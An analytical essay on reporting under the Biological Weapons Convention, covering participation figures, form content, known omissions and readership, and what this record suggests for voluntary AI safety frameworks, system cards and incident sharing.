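# Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention and what it predicts for voluntary AI transparency

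## How voluntary reporting works under the weapons treaties and in AI

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological and toxin weapons. Since 1987, its members have been asked to submit a report every year. The reports at first covered matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and a 1991 revision added biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. No inspector checks these reports, and a state that sends none faces no penalty. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have similarly promised to publish how they handle dangerous capabilities, to document their models, and to tell others when something goes wrong.

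Governments have a poor record of reporting under the BWC. Shearer, Potter and colleagues point out in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) that no more than half of the treaty's members sent a report in any year before 2021. If governments report this badly on a matter as grave as biological weapons, voluntary reporting on AI may be poor too.

In most years, most states did not submit their forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, even though they had a treaty, a United Nations office to collect the forms and decades of practice. On this record, AI companies with trade secrets to guard would probably report even less, but that depends on why the states didn't report. A health ministry may have had nobody free to fill in the forms, while a defence ministry may have had something to hide. A rich technology company can't give lack of staff as its reason for not reporting.

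### A ban without inspectors

The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, was the first international treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Its 189 parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they hold or turn them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else get them. A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The treaty has no international organisation to implement it, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit notes in its background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development...* (2025).

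The BWC has no inspectors to investigate alleged violations, so accusations tend to remain unresolved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the treaty, and that Russia accuses the United States of the same, pointing to laboratories in Ukraine.

Part of the difficulty is that research for a vaccine and research for a weapon often look the same from outside (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*). Biological weapons are also easier to conceal than nuclear ones. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, a covert weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees, while it was a party to the treaty. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues,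 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts to study whether verification was technically possible, and in 1994 they set up a second body, the Ad Hoc Group, to work out a regime that would strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a verification protocol ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Wasil and colleagues report two American objections. The first was that the protocol would not catch cheats, since Ambassador Mahley argued that a proliferator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The second was that it would expose companies' proprietary information. The two objections are compatible, because an inspection can expose an honest company's secrets and still miss a cheat.

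Verification has since returned to the agenda, but with little progress. A working group that the parties created in 2022 has a mandate to discuss it. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly an AI system for verifying the treaty, but in March 2026 Smith and colleagues found that the idea had not moved beyond exploratory discussion.

### What the yearly reports were meant to do

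In 1986, with no inspections in prospect, the parties agreed instead to exchange information every year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. The exchanges became known as confidence-building measures (CBMs), and a state's yearly set of forms is called a CBM report.

The term "confidence-building measure" comes from Cold War diplomacy, where it covered things like crisis hotlines and invitations to watch a rival's military exercises. Such measures help when two governments both want to avoid a conflict but can't see what the other is doing. For example, if a country builds a high-containment laboratory near a border and officially reports what it is for and who runs it, the neighbouring country has somewhat less reason to assume the worst. This works only if the report is honest, and the measure includes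 no way to enforce that.

The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) describes how the reporting system developed. The 1986 conference chose four topics for states to report on: laboratories, unusual outbreaks, publication of research, and contacts between scientists. Experts from 39 countries met the following spring to draw up forms and set the timetable. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. In 1991 the parties added current biodefence programmes, national legislation, past weapons and defence programmes, and vaccine plants, and introduced a cover form on which a state can tick "nothing to declare". They last changed the forms in 2011, when they dropped the one on scientific contacts.

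The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small UN office in Geneva, dates only from 2006. In 2022 the parties decided to enlarge it from three staff to four. It sends reminders, receives the reports and distributes them. Each state chooses whether its report is open to the public or only to the other parties.

Daniel Feakes, chief of the ISU, told the parties in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023) that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and cannot be used to assess compliance. The ISU has no mandate to judge whether the information in a report is valid. In August 2025, Feakes repeated that the measures cannot be used to assess compliance and added that they were not designed to do so, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). In CBW Events' *Confidence-building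 and transparency at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie, a longtime observer of the treaty's meetings, describes broad agreement that the forms contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying.

Even if all 189 reports arrived on time in a given year, they would not prove that nobody has biological weapons. The fairer test of the system is whether the parties become less suspicious of each other, but Shearer and colleagues judge that CBMs have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance.

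### Political commitments and legal duties

A legal duty comes from a treaty or a statute. A government or company that ignores it breaks the law, and others can challenge it in court or in whatever body the treaty provides. If it breaks a political commitment, which is a promise with no legal force, it may lose some of its reputation or face an awkward question at the next meeting, but others have no legal breach to act on.

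Under the BWC, the ban on weapons is a legal duty, while the yearly report is a political commitment. In the 1986 text, the parties agreed that they "are to implement" the measures, which sounds firm, but later conferences only "urged" them or "called upon" them to report. Diplomats have called the commitment "politically binding", but according to Shearer and colleagues, the parties still disagree, nearly four decades later, about whether this means that they must report or that they should.

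Writers on AI have also gotten this wrong. Wasil and colleagues describe the yearly reports as required. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the BWC among treaties that provide for third-party verification. Both errors make the treaty look stronger than it is.

By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, legally requires its 193 members to declare, for instance, any chemical weapons stockpiles and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives the declarations and sends inspectors to check them. A member that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection, which can start within 12 hours of notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters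 vote.

The CWC's verification system does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. But the system did produce a formal finding that Syria had used them, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the treaty's organisation. The BWC has no body that could make such a finding.

Guthrie notes that many people see confidence-building and verification as points on one continuum, with informal arrangements at one end and legally binding ones at the other. That view seems right for the content of a report, since the same form could serve either purpose, but it is less helpful for understanding what happens when the form isn't submitted.

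### The AI promises

The comparison between arms control and AI reporting came partly from the AI industry itself. OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on it, and Shoker and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, applied the diplomatic term "confidence-building measures" to AI. They favoured such measures because they are easy to negotiate and can draw in parties who would balk at a treaty. They also saw it as an advantage that parties can easily modify or discard the measures, though this flexibility suits those who make a promise more than those who rely on it.

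Three kinds of promise matter here, most of them made by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Model documentation, usually a system card, accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, its limits, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. Incident sharing means telling other companies, a government or the public about events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted in ways its developer had not authorised.

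### Five ways to measure a reporting system

Shearer and colleagues attribute the weakness of CBMs to low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis. Adding punctuality gives five measures, which apply equally to a treaty and to a company's promise and are more informative than asking only whether states or companies report.

*Coverage* is the share of those asked to report who do so. It is simple to define for the BWC, which has 189 known parties. For AI, somebody has to decide which companies count as having been asked. If only willing companies sign a pledge, coverage among signatories may be high even though the calculation leaves out the companies that most need watching.

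*Timeliness* is the share of participants who report by the deadline or, for incidents, the number of days between the event (or its discovery) and the report. Even a report filed on time can come long after the event it describes. A laboratory that opens in January, for example, need not appear in a CBM report until April of the following year, about fifteen months later. That delay may be tolerable for a building, but the natural deadline for a system card is the day the model is released, because people start relying on the model then.

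*Completeness* covers how much of the requested information a report contains and whether that information is true. Gaps are easier to spot than falsehoods. Feakes observed that some states send a general statement with no forms, and that others send only what is new. But a state with something to hide can tick the same box as a state with nothing to declare. Incident sharing in AI has the same weakness. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), regular sharing is evidence that an organisation finds and acknowledges some incidents, but further mechanisms would be needed to show that it has shared them all. Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders may struggle to verify the results in system cards, and that rival states could have reasons to exaggerate or understate what a model can do.

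*Access* means who may read a report. Wider access is usually better, but it can make reports less complete. An organisation that shares an incident bears the embarrassment alone while everyone else learns from it, so it may tell a small group of peers things that it would never publish. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes anonymised and access-controlled sharing for roughly this reason. Even a public report can be hard to find or understand. In 2023 many system cards were on code-sharing websites that policymakers rarely visit, in language that people outside machine learning could find hard to follow.

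*Use* is whether anyone reads the reports, checks them or acts on them. It is the hardest of the five to measure, because it is much easier to count the reports that arrive than the decisions they change. Under the BWC, nobody has the formal job of compiling or analysing the reports, so each government decides whether to read them. *AI Security Priorities* raises a similar worry about AI, arguing that incident sharing has to get beyond "high-level promises of cooperation" and become part of day-to-day operations.

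A voluntary reporting scheme can have high coverage even if its members don't use the reports. Suppose twenty ferry companies agree to report every year on fires aboard their ships. Nineteen do, seventeen of them on time, so coverage is 95 per cent. All nineteen reports are complete and honest. A secretary puts them in a password-protected folder that any member can open. One report describes how a car battery caught fire on a lower deck and the sprinkler valve stuck shut. Two other members run ships with the same valve, but neither opens the folder, because each considers the exercise finished once it has sent in its own report. One of those ships later has a battery fire, and its valve also sticks. The secretary then accurately announces that 95 per cent of members reported, but that figure doesn't reflect the two companies' failure to read the earlier report.

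## How many states report under the Biological Weapons Convention, and why others do not

In 2024, 113 of the treaty's 187 parties (60 per cent) sent in a CBM report, more than in any earlier year. Only 17 states took part in the first exchange, in 1987. Participation in this voluntary system has grown a good deal without penalties, but it took 34 years to reach half of the parties.

### Coverage since 1987

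The BWC Implementation Support Unit has published a table showing which states reported each year up to 2021. Guthrie gives totals for 2023 and 2024 in his reports for CBW Events, and the Unit's count for 2025 runs to 12 September.

| Year | Reports | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | First exchange |
| 1991 | 43 | Parties expand the forms |
| 1996 | 52 | Highest total of the 1990s |
| 2003 | 35 | Lowest total since 1990 |
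| 2007 | 66 | ISU starts sending reminders |
| 2016 | 83 | Review conference |
| 2021 | 92 | Half of the parties report for the first time |
| 2023 | 106 | First total above 100 |
| 2024 | 113 | Record |
| 2025 | 108 | Up to 12 September only |

The fall in reports between 1996 and 2003 began while the parties were negotiating the verification protocol that the United States rejected in 2001. Governments may have seen little point in filling in voluntary forms when compulsory ones seemed likely, and then become discouraged when the talks failed. The figures fit the first explanation better than the second, because the number of reports had already dropped to 38 by 1999 and barely changed in 2001 and 2002.

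Until 2006 nobody at the United Nations had explicit authority to send reminders, chase late reports or help states with the forms. Officials put whatever arrived into a single document, typically over 1,000 pages long and in a mixture of six languages, and sent printed copies to diplomatic missions. The ISU now writes to each state's contact point, the official in charge of preparing the report, three months before the deadline. In the first year it did this, reports rose from 58 to 66, which suggests that some governments just needed reminding. But reports had already recovered from 35 in 2003 to 58 in 2006, and the ISU can't have caused that because it was only just coming into existence.

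Guthrie attributes the 2016 peak to that year's review conference, which led the parties to pay more attention to the forms. Reports fell back to 78 the next year. Review conferences are held every five years, and the total also jumped when one met in 1991, from 29 to 43. But a conference doesn't always have this effect, since the total rose by only one in 2001 and fell by two in 2011.

Reporting has trended upward since 2017. By mid-August 2025 the ISU had received 14 more reports than at the same point in 2024, and by 12 September 57 per cent of the parties, by then 189, had reported. The ISU expected the year to end with a new record.

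### Regular, occasional and silent states

A yearly total does not show whether the same states report each time. In August 2025, Feakes told the parties that 63 states had reported in every one of the previous six years and 35 had never reported (United Nations, 2025). That leaves 91, almost half of the parties, which have reported at some time but missed at least one of those six years. Feakes's figures come from a speech-recognition transcript, which may contain an occasional wrong digit.

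The number of states that report every year does not seem to have grown. In its 2022 history of the measures, the ISU counted 65 states that reported every year from 2017 to 2021, about the same as Feakes's 63. The two periods differ in length, and Feakes's 63 would not yet include a state that has reported every year only since 2021. Still, most of the recent increase seems to come from states that used to report occasionally or not at all.

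Nine states reported every year from 1987 to 2021: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's record includes the Soviet Union's reports, which it submitted while running a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat. A perfect reporting record is good evidence that a government has staff to complete the reports, but much weaker evidence that it is not hiding anything.

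The number of states that have never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, according to Feakes. The actual fall may be a little smaller. The ISU's table shows that 52 parties had never reported by the end of 2021 and that only three states reported for the first time that year, which implies that about 55 had never reported in 2020. On either count, at least about 20 governments have started to report within five years.

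Feakes considers the first report the hardest, and he took it as a good sign that nine states had sent their first in 2025. Some newcomers do keep reporting. Mauritania and the State of Palestine had never reported by 2021, but by September 2025 both had done so in at least three of the previous five years. But by 2021, 20 states had sent one report in an earlier year and none since. North Korea's only report by then was from 1990. Of the five states that reported for the first time between 2017 and 2020, El Salvador and the Maldives kept reporting, Suriname missed a year, and the Dominican Republic and Honduras stopped.

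Many states that report do so late. In 2025, 67 of the treaty's 188 parties (36 per cent) reported by the 15 April deadline, and another 41 reports arrived by 12 September. Punctuality has improved quickly since 2020, when only 39 of 183 parties (21 per cent) met the deadline.

### Is participation still low?

Three in five parties reported in 2024, and the number of states that do not report has fallen sharply. Shearer and colleagues' inclusion of low participation among the weaknesses of CBMs is therefore arguably out of date.

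The objection is right that most parties now report, but the 60 per cent includes states that reported after the deadline. The latest figure for reporting on time is 36 per cent, and about 33 per cent of parties report every year. These stricter measures are reasonable, because a country that worries about its neighbour's laboratories needs the neighbour's report every year.

The early years of CBMs may be more relevant to a forecast about AI than the latest ones, because AI companies' promises are only a few years old. Between 1987 and 1990, no more than 29 states reported in any year. The recent figures are more useful for judging what can raise low coverage.

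### Why states don't report

How far this record applies to AI companies depends on why states don't report. One reason is that the report is hard to prepare. The contact point, the official who prepares it, might work in the foreign ministry. This official needs the health ministry to describe its high-security laboratories and any unusual outbreaks, the defence ministry to describe its biodefence research, and perhaps a medicines regulator to list the vaccine plants. Feakes told the parties that in many countries the contact point has no legal mandate or institutional authority to require any of this. The official can only ask colleagues, who have their own work to do. They also have little time, because the report covers a calendar year and is due three and a half months after it ends. Feakes added that states lack staff, that officials don't know the forms well, and that many governments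 have no structure for coordinating the answers.

Some states have nobody assigned to request the information a report requires. In 2006 the parties agreed that each would name a contact point, but by January 2022 only 129 of 183 had done so.

Those who do hold the job are often new to it. In late 2024 the ISU surveyed contact points from about 90 states at a workshop in Geneva, and around 60 people answered. The largest group, 42 per cent, had worked on the reports for only one or two years. A third spent more than two weeks on each report, and another fifth spent about two weeks. Asked how well prepared they felt, 18 per cent were confident and 33 per cent thought they could manage, while 39 per cent had only basic knowledge and wanted guidance, and 10 per cent needed a lot of help. So about half wanted help, and if they move on after a couple of years, their successors will want the same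 help.

The survey is a poor guide to why some states never report. Feakes cautioned that the respondents were not necessarily representative. Their governments were interested enough in the treaty to send them to a workshop about it. The questions also concerned how officials prepare reports, so the survey could not detect a minister's lack of interest.

Bhutan told the same August 2025 session that the main problem for many states is a lack of sustained technical capacity, not a lack of political will. Other delegations agreed, as Guthrie records in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Bhutan's own record only partly supports this, because it reported every year from 2017 to 2021 despite being a small country with few resources.

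The list of states that had never reported by 2021 gives the capacity argument some support. It includes Burundi, the Central African Republic, Nauru, Niue and Tonga, where officials probably have more urgent work than reporting that they have no biodefence programme. But it also includes Monaco, which is rich, and two other rich countries, Kuwait and Iceland, had sent only one and three reports in 35 years. A state with little to report can also tick "nothing to declare" for most of the topics.

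Weak incentives are a better explanation for states like these. Shearer and colleagues argue that without a verification protocol, the treaty lacks the institutional capacity to support or enforce its parties' commitments. Guthrie suggests that states may also hold back because they aren't sure what CBMs achieve. The most tangible benefit is domestic, because compiling a report requires ministries that rarely talk to each other to share information and shows the government whether it knows about all the relevant activities on its territory. A government that has never compiled one may not realise that it would benefit.

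Outright political reluctance is harder to find. Some delegations at the August 2025 session preferred developing verification to improving CBMs, which could be a reason to boycott the forms, but Russia, Iran and Algeria all report even though they insisted at that session that CBMs can't replace a legally binding instrument. A government with a secret programme also has little reason to stay silent, since a misleading report probably attracts less attention than no report. North Korea, which the United States accuses of breaking the treaty, may be an exception.

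In 2012 and 2013 the parties agreed that it would be valuable for states that report rarely or never to explain why. In January 2022 the ISU had still received little information from these states, and in August 2025 Feakes told the parties much the same. Workload probably explains much of the lateness and irregularity among states that try to report. It is also a plausible explanation for the 35 states that have never reported, but it is a guess made mostly by people outside those states.

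### Training, a website and partial reports

Officials complain mainly about the work involved in reporting, so the ISU and its donors have tried to make it easier. Between 2022 and August 2025, the ISU ran 55 training events at the request of states, with 1,888 participants from 145 of the treaty's parties. Experts from 22 states helped by explaining how their own governments prepare a report. Feakes attributed the rise in reports largely to this outreach, along with greater interest among states.

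The timing partly supports him. The yearly total rose by about three and a half reports a year between 2017 and 2021, and by seven a year between 2021 and 2024. However, the long rise began after 2003, well before any of these events. Training was also not entirely new in 2022, since the ISU had run several online sessions in 2020 and 2021 and credited its outreach for the record totals in those years.

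A more serious problem is that states receive this training by asking for it. A government that asks for help with its report has probably already decided to send one, and might have done so without help. Other things also changed in the same years. From late 2023 the treaty's working group discussed CBMs repeatedly, which may have drawn attention to them as the 2016 conference did. Germany's delegation thought the ISU's published statistics on reporting had made governments more aware of the forms and had probably caused the rise.

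Training has also reached many states that still don't report. Even if all 108 states that had reported by 12 September 2025 were among the 145 with trained officials, at least 37 of the 145 had not yet reported that year. Some of them may do so later, and training in July could not have helped a state meet an April deadline. Other states reported before they were trained. Mauritania, for example, had already reported at least twice when it held a national workshop on the treaty in January 2025. A fair test of the training would compare states that received it in 2022 with similar states that were still waiting for it.

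The online platform the ISU launched in March 2024 explains even less of the rise. States can fill in the forms on it in any of the six official UN languages, and it can translate finished reports between those languages. But only 30 of the 102 reports received by mid-August 2025 came through the platform, because most states still email a document. An earlier version handled 21 of the 92 reports in 2021, so the share rose only from 23 to 29 per cent. AI might eventually save officials more time. Smith and colleagues propose using it to flag inconsistencies in a state's reporting, but as of March 2026 they knew of no case of anyone using AI to support reporting under the treaty.

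The third remedy is a "step-by-step" approach, in which a state submits the forms it can complete and adds the others in later years. Australia, Canada, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Republic of Korea and Switzerland submitted a paper on it, *Step-by-step approach in CBM participation* (2013), and the parties agreed to consider the idea. They also agreed that a "less than perfect" first report would have no negative consequences. The number of states reporting rose from 65 in 2013 to 73 in 2015, which is encouraging but well within the range of earlier changes.

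A state that sends only one of the six forms presumably still counts toward the yearly total of reporting states, so partial reports could raise that total faster than they increase the information the parties exchange. Delegates seem aware of this. In Guthrie's account of the August 2025 session, they encouraged partial reports only as a step toward full ones. That seems a sensible compromise, although the parties cannot make a state move from partial to full reports.

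All this help depends on donors. When the parties designed CBMs in the 1980s, the UN said that its regular budget would not cover the cost, and the parties did not explicitly commit to paying it either. Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for the training in 2020 and 2021, and voluntary contributions have paid for most of the outreach since. Feakes warned that recent progress could reverse if contributions stopped. He suggested that the parties consider funding some of the work from assessed contributions, the fixed shares that every party owes.

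### The Working Group's proposals

The working group that the parties created in 2022 has been negotiating measures to strengthen the treaty. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, circulated a first collated draft in July 2025. The draft's proposals on CBMs included a training programme led by the ISU, a network for states to help each other, support for partial reports, and a process for reviewing the forms. Under another proposal, development projects in biology would include help with preparing reports. Bhutan welcomed this as an incentive to report.

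As Guthrie describes it, the draft would not have obliged any state to report. Several delegations wanted to end the old argument about what "politically binding" means by making reports mandatory. Switzerland more cautiously suggested that the parties could consider turning some of the forms into legally binding declarations if they later negotiated a verification system.

The parties also disagreed about funding. Iran wanted online training instead of meetings in Geneva, and it wanted voluntary funds to pay for the assistance network. If the parties request more detail on the forms, each report becomes more useful, but fewer states may send one.

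The hardest dispute was over which changes the text should mention. Russia wants states to report on their military biomedical work in other countries and on plants that make animal vaccines. Germany and others favour voluntary extras, such as visits to laboratories or reviews of each other's legislation. Guthrie reports in *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that in February 2026 some delegations insisted that the text list past proposals of both kinds or neither, and that the session reached no conclusion on the paragraph.

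The argument resumed at the group's ninth session in August 2026, as Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia again pressed for the text to cover proposals that states had already made. The chair referred the matter to a small group led by Peru, whose delegate drafted a compromise. On the last day, Iran and the United States asked for more time to consider it. Australia did the same that afternoon, explaining that a small delegation could not attend every discussion at once, but withdrew its reservation before the meeting closed. The chair then declared paragraph 13 agreed, according to the United Nations transcript. This completed provisional agreement on the whole CBM section, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

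Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional. Delegates accept them on the understanding that they will later accept the whole report, and if the report fails, nobody has to honour the parts. The group works by consensus, so one state can block everything. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, up from about half in December 2025, when CBW Events (2025) reported on the seventh session. They still disagreed about trade restrictions and about who may give money to a fund for cooperation. Either dispute could prevent agreement on the section about laboratory reports, even though neither concerns those reports.

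The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of the parties follows on 14–16 December. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties failed to agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure at the previous annual meeting. They had planned three days of talks but adopted their report on the first day.

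Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the working group, expects an agreement in December. But he warned in August that without one the whole process "risks imploding". If the group agrees on a report, it would still have to go to the review conference in 2027. The chair wants that conference to put some of the measures into effect immediately, because the following one is not due until 2032.

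## What the biological reports contain and who reads them

The forms that the working group has been arguing about have barely changed since 1991. There are six, lettered A to G with Form D since removed, and a cover sheet called Form 0.

| Form | What a state reports | Agreed in |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence research programmes | 1991 |
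| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 |
| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Plants that make vaccines for people | 1991 |

Form A contains most of the detail. In part 1, a state lists its laboratories at biosafety level 4, where staff handle germs that cause serious disease, spread easily and usually have no effective treatment. For each laboratory, it gives the address, owner, floor area of the sealed units, a description of the work, and the source of funding, including whether the defence ministry pays.

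A good answer can be quite informative. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) takes its model answer from an Australian report that listed four such sites. In 2011, staff at one of them, in Queensland, replaced their safety cabinets and diagnosed Hendra virus, only in horses. Australia added that its defence department paid for none of the work there.

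In part 2, a state says whether it does research on defence against biological weapons. If it does, it describes the programme's aims, budget, main activities and contractors. It also fills in a sheet for each site that devotes a "substantial proportion" of its resources to the programme, listing the laboratory space at each containment level and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and scientists.

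This information shows other governments what a state could do, but not what it intends to do. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) distinguish a state's capacity (its buildings, equipment, people and money) from its knowledge and its intent. Their example is Fort Detrick in Maryland, which has much more capacity now than when it housed an American biological warfare laboratory, although its research is now peaceful. Form A could therefore look fairly similar for a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory, even if both governments truthfully answered every question about floor space and staff.

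### Reporting without saying much

On Form 0, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each topic. Both options are sensible, since a small island with no high-security laboratory and no biodefence programme has nothing to put on Form A, and a country whose laws haven't changed shouldn't have to resubmit them every April. A state that ticks "nothing new" gives the year of its last full answer, and readers have to find that report to see the content.

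The BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU) has told the parties that they differ over when to tick "nothing new" on the cover sheet, and that the sheet has no separate boxes for the two halves of the laboratory question. The ISU takes its yearly statistics from this sheet, so it has trouble producing accurate figures even on which topics states have covered. Some states also leave out forms or send a general statement instead.

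A state can also answer every question and still leave out a lot. It must describe individual laboratories only at biosafety level 4, and if it has none, it ticks the highest level it has. But diplomats and independent experts told Shearer and colleagues that much research on dangerous germs takes place at levels 2 and 3. This omission is big but understandable, because listing all of those laboratories could be prohibitively difficult for a country with a large research sector.

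The biodefence form has a similar gap because it gives no figure for a "substantial proportion". If two governments each had a laboratory that spent a tenth of its budget on biodefence, one could list its laboratory and the other could leave it out. A vaccine plant may be missing from Form G because another country's authority licensed its products. Between 2017 and 2019, several governments proposed closing the gap in Form G.

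Governments also differ in good faith over what some questions mean. They disagree about what counts as biodefence, and key terms change meaning in translation. One 2018 proposal was to clarify that the biodefence question covers civilian as well as military programmes, which suggests that some states had been reading it more narrowly.

Shearer and colleagues' interviewees worried most about deliberate omissions. Several argued that without a legal duty, governments share only what they want to share, and are unlikely to report anything incriminating or anything that others couldn't already find elsewhere. The study's sample leaned towards governments that report regularly, so these criticisms came mostly from people inside the system. Interviewees pointed out that nobody has the job of asking a state about a gap in its report, which makes it hard to tell whether an official was careless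 or the government was dishonest.

### Old questions

Asking about floor area and staff numbers made sense in 1991, because governments were mainly worried about large, secret state programmes that made battlefield weapons. Shearer and colleagues' interviewees said that researchers can now do on a small scale what once took large quantities of dangerous germs, and that many people with the relevant skills work in universities and companies that the forms don't cover.

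The internet has made other parts of the report less valuable. Anyone can search a database of scientific papers, and news of a strange outbreak usually appears online long before the following April. The UN's guide suggests that officials use a search engine to find basic information about their own country's laboratories and publications, and a foreign government could do the same search.

Between 2018 and 2020, the parties submitted ten working papers on the confidence-building measures (CBMs). The proposals included asking states for short descriptions of their national laws and information about exports of genetically modified organisms. The meetings reached no consensus on any outcome. The last changes to the CBMs, made in 2011, were mostly deletions and simplifications.

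Improving the questions is difficult partly because the extra workload may mean fewer reports, and partly because of distrust, which the reporting system is supposed to reduce. For example, several interviewees thought Russia's proposal to report military biological work in other countries was politically motivated. One said that the information would be interesting in principle but that they couldn't take the proposal seriously, and feared that someone would twist the answers into disinformation.

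### What Moscow and Washington left out

The Soviet Union sent a report every year from 1987 while it was developing biological weapons, and it disclosed none of that work. Staff shortages can't explain the omission. The laboratory form made it easy, because the parties had agreed to list laboratories that handle dangerous material "for permitted purposes", and developing weapons is not a permitted purpose.

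In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia admitted to an offensive programme that had run from 1946 until March 1992, seventeen years after the ban took effect. It did so on Form F, which the parties had just introduced for states to report any offensive or defensive programme they had run since 1946. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas cover the programme and its aftermath in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

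American and British officials found the Russian account seriously incomplete. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western teams never got into the Russian military's laboratories. The US State Department has since complained in its compliance reports that Russia's CBM reports don't show whether it destroyed or converted what remained of the programme. More recently it has accused Russia of still having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

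It seems unlikely that Russia admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme because of Form F, though the form deserves some credit for giving it an official place to do so. Western governments had known about the programme since Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin's new government had its own reasons to break with the Soviet past.

The United States also reported every year and left things out, though its omissions were less serious. In September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed three secret projects that were missing from the American CBM reports, in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and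 had used it to grow harmless bacteria. Pentagon officials also planned to make a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had engineered, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

American officials insisted that the projects were defensive and legal. They may well have been right, although some arms-control specialists thought that building a bomblet crossed the line. Leaving the projects out of the American reports is harder to defend, because the United States could have reported that they existed and what they were for while keeping the recipe for a vaccine-resistant germ secret, as it had good reason to do. The biodefence form asks a state to summarise the "principal" activities of each programme, and a lawyer could argue that three small projects weren't principal. But American officials would hardly have accepted another country's explanation that a germ factory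 was only a test if it came after an American satellite had spotted the factory in a desert.

Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, and journalists exposed the American projects. There is no sign that anyone caught either government by reading its CBM reports. We can't infer from two known cases how many other reports are false or incomplete.

### Public and restricted reports

As of August 2025, the ISU had received 102 reports for the year, and 65 per cent of them were open only to other parties, according to the United Nations transcript. That left about 36 current reports that a researcher or journalist could read, from fewer than one in five of the treaty's 189 parties.

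The growth in reporting has done very little for these readers, because the number of governments that make their reports public has stayed roughly the same. In 2021, 92 states reported, and between 35 and 40 per cent of the reports, or about 32 to 37, were public. For 2023, Shearer and colleagues counted 31 public reports out of 104.

Governments may restrict their reports for reasons other than secrecy. People interviewed by Shearer and colleagues said that some governments may not know that their reports are closed. Others may have chosen the restricted option years ago and never reconsidered it. According to the UN's 2015 guide, the ISU would put a state's report in the closed part of its website unless the state asked otherwise. Some governments publish similar or more sensitive information about their laboratories and laws elsewhere, for example in assessments for the World Health Organization.

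If habit is the main cause, an easy remedy would be for the ISU to ask every state each year whether it still wants its report closed, or to make publication the default. A state with a few sensitive answers could restrict those and publish the rest. Belgium and the United States already do something like this. For 2023, each sent one public version and one restricted version.

Restricting a report also makes it harder for other governments to read. When the ISU planned its current platform, it said that automatic translation would work only on public reports, because the translation relies on outside software. About a third of the reports from 2017 to 2021 were in languages other than English. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about a million dollars a year for human translators, or nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. A diplomat who reads only English may therefore have access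 to a restricted report in Russian or Arabic but be unable to read it.

### Who reads them

At the ISU's workshop for contact points in late 2024, staff asked the officials whether they looked at other states' reports. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29 per cent never did, 30 per cent hardly ever did, 34 per cent sometimes did, and 7 per cent, or about four people, did so regularly.

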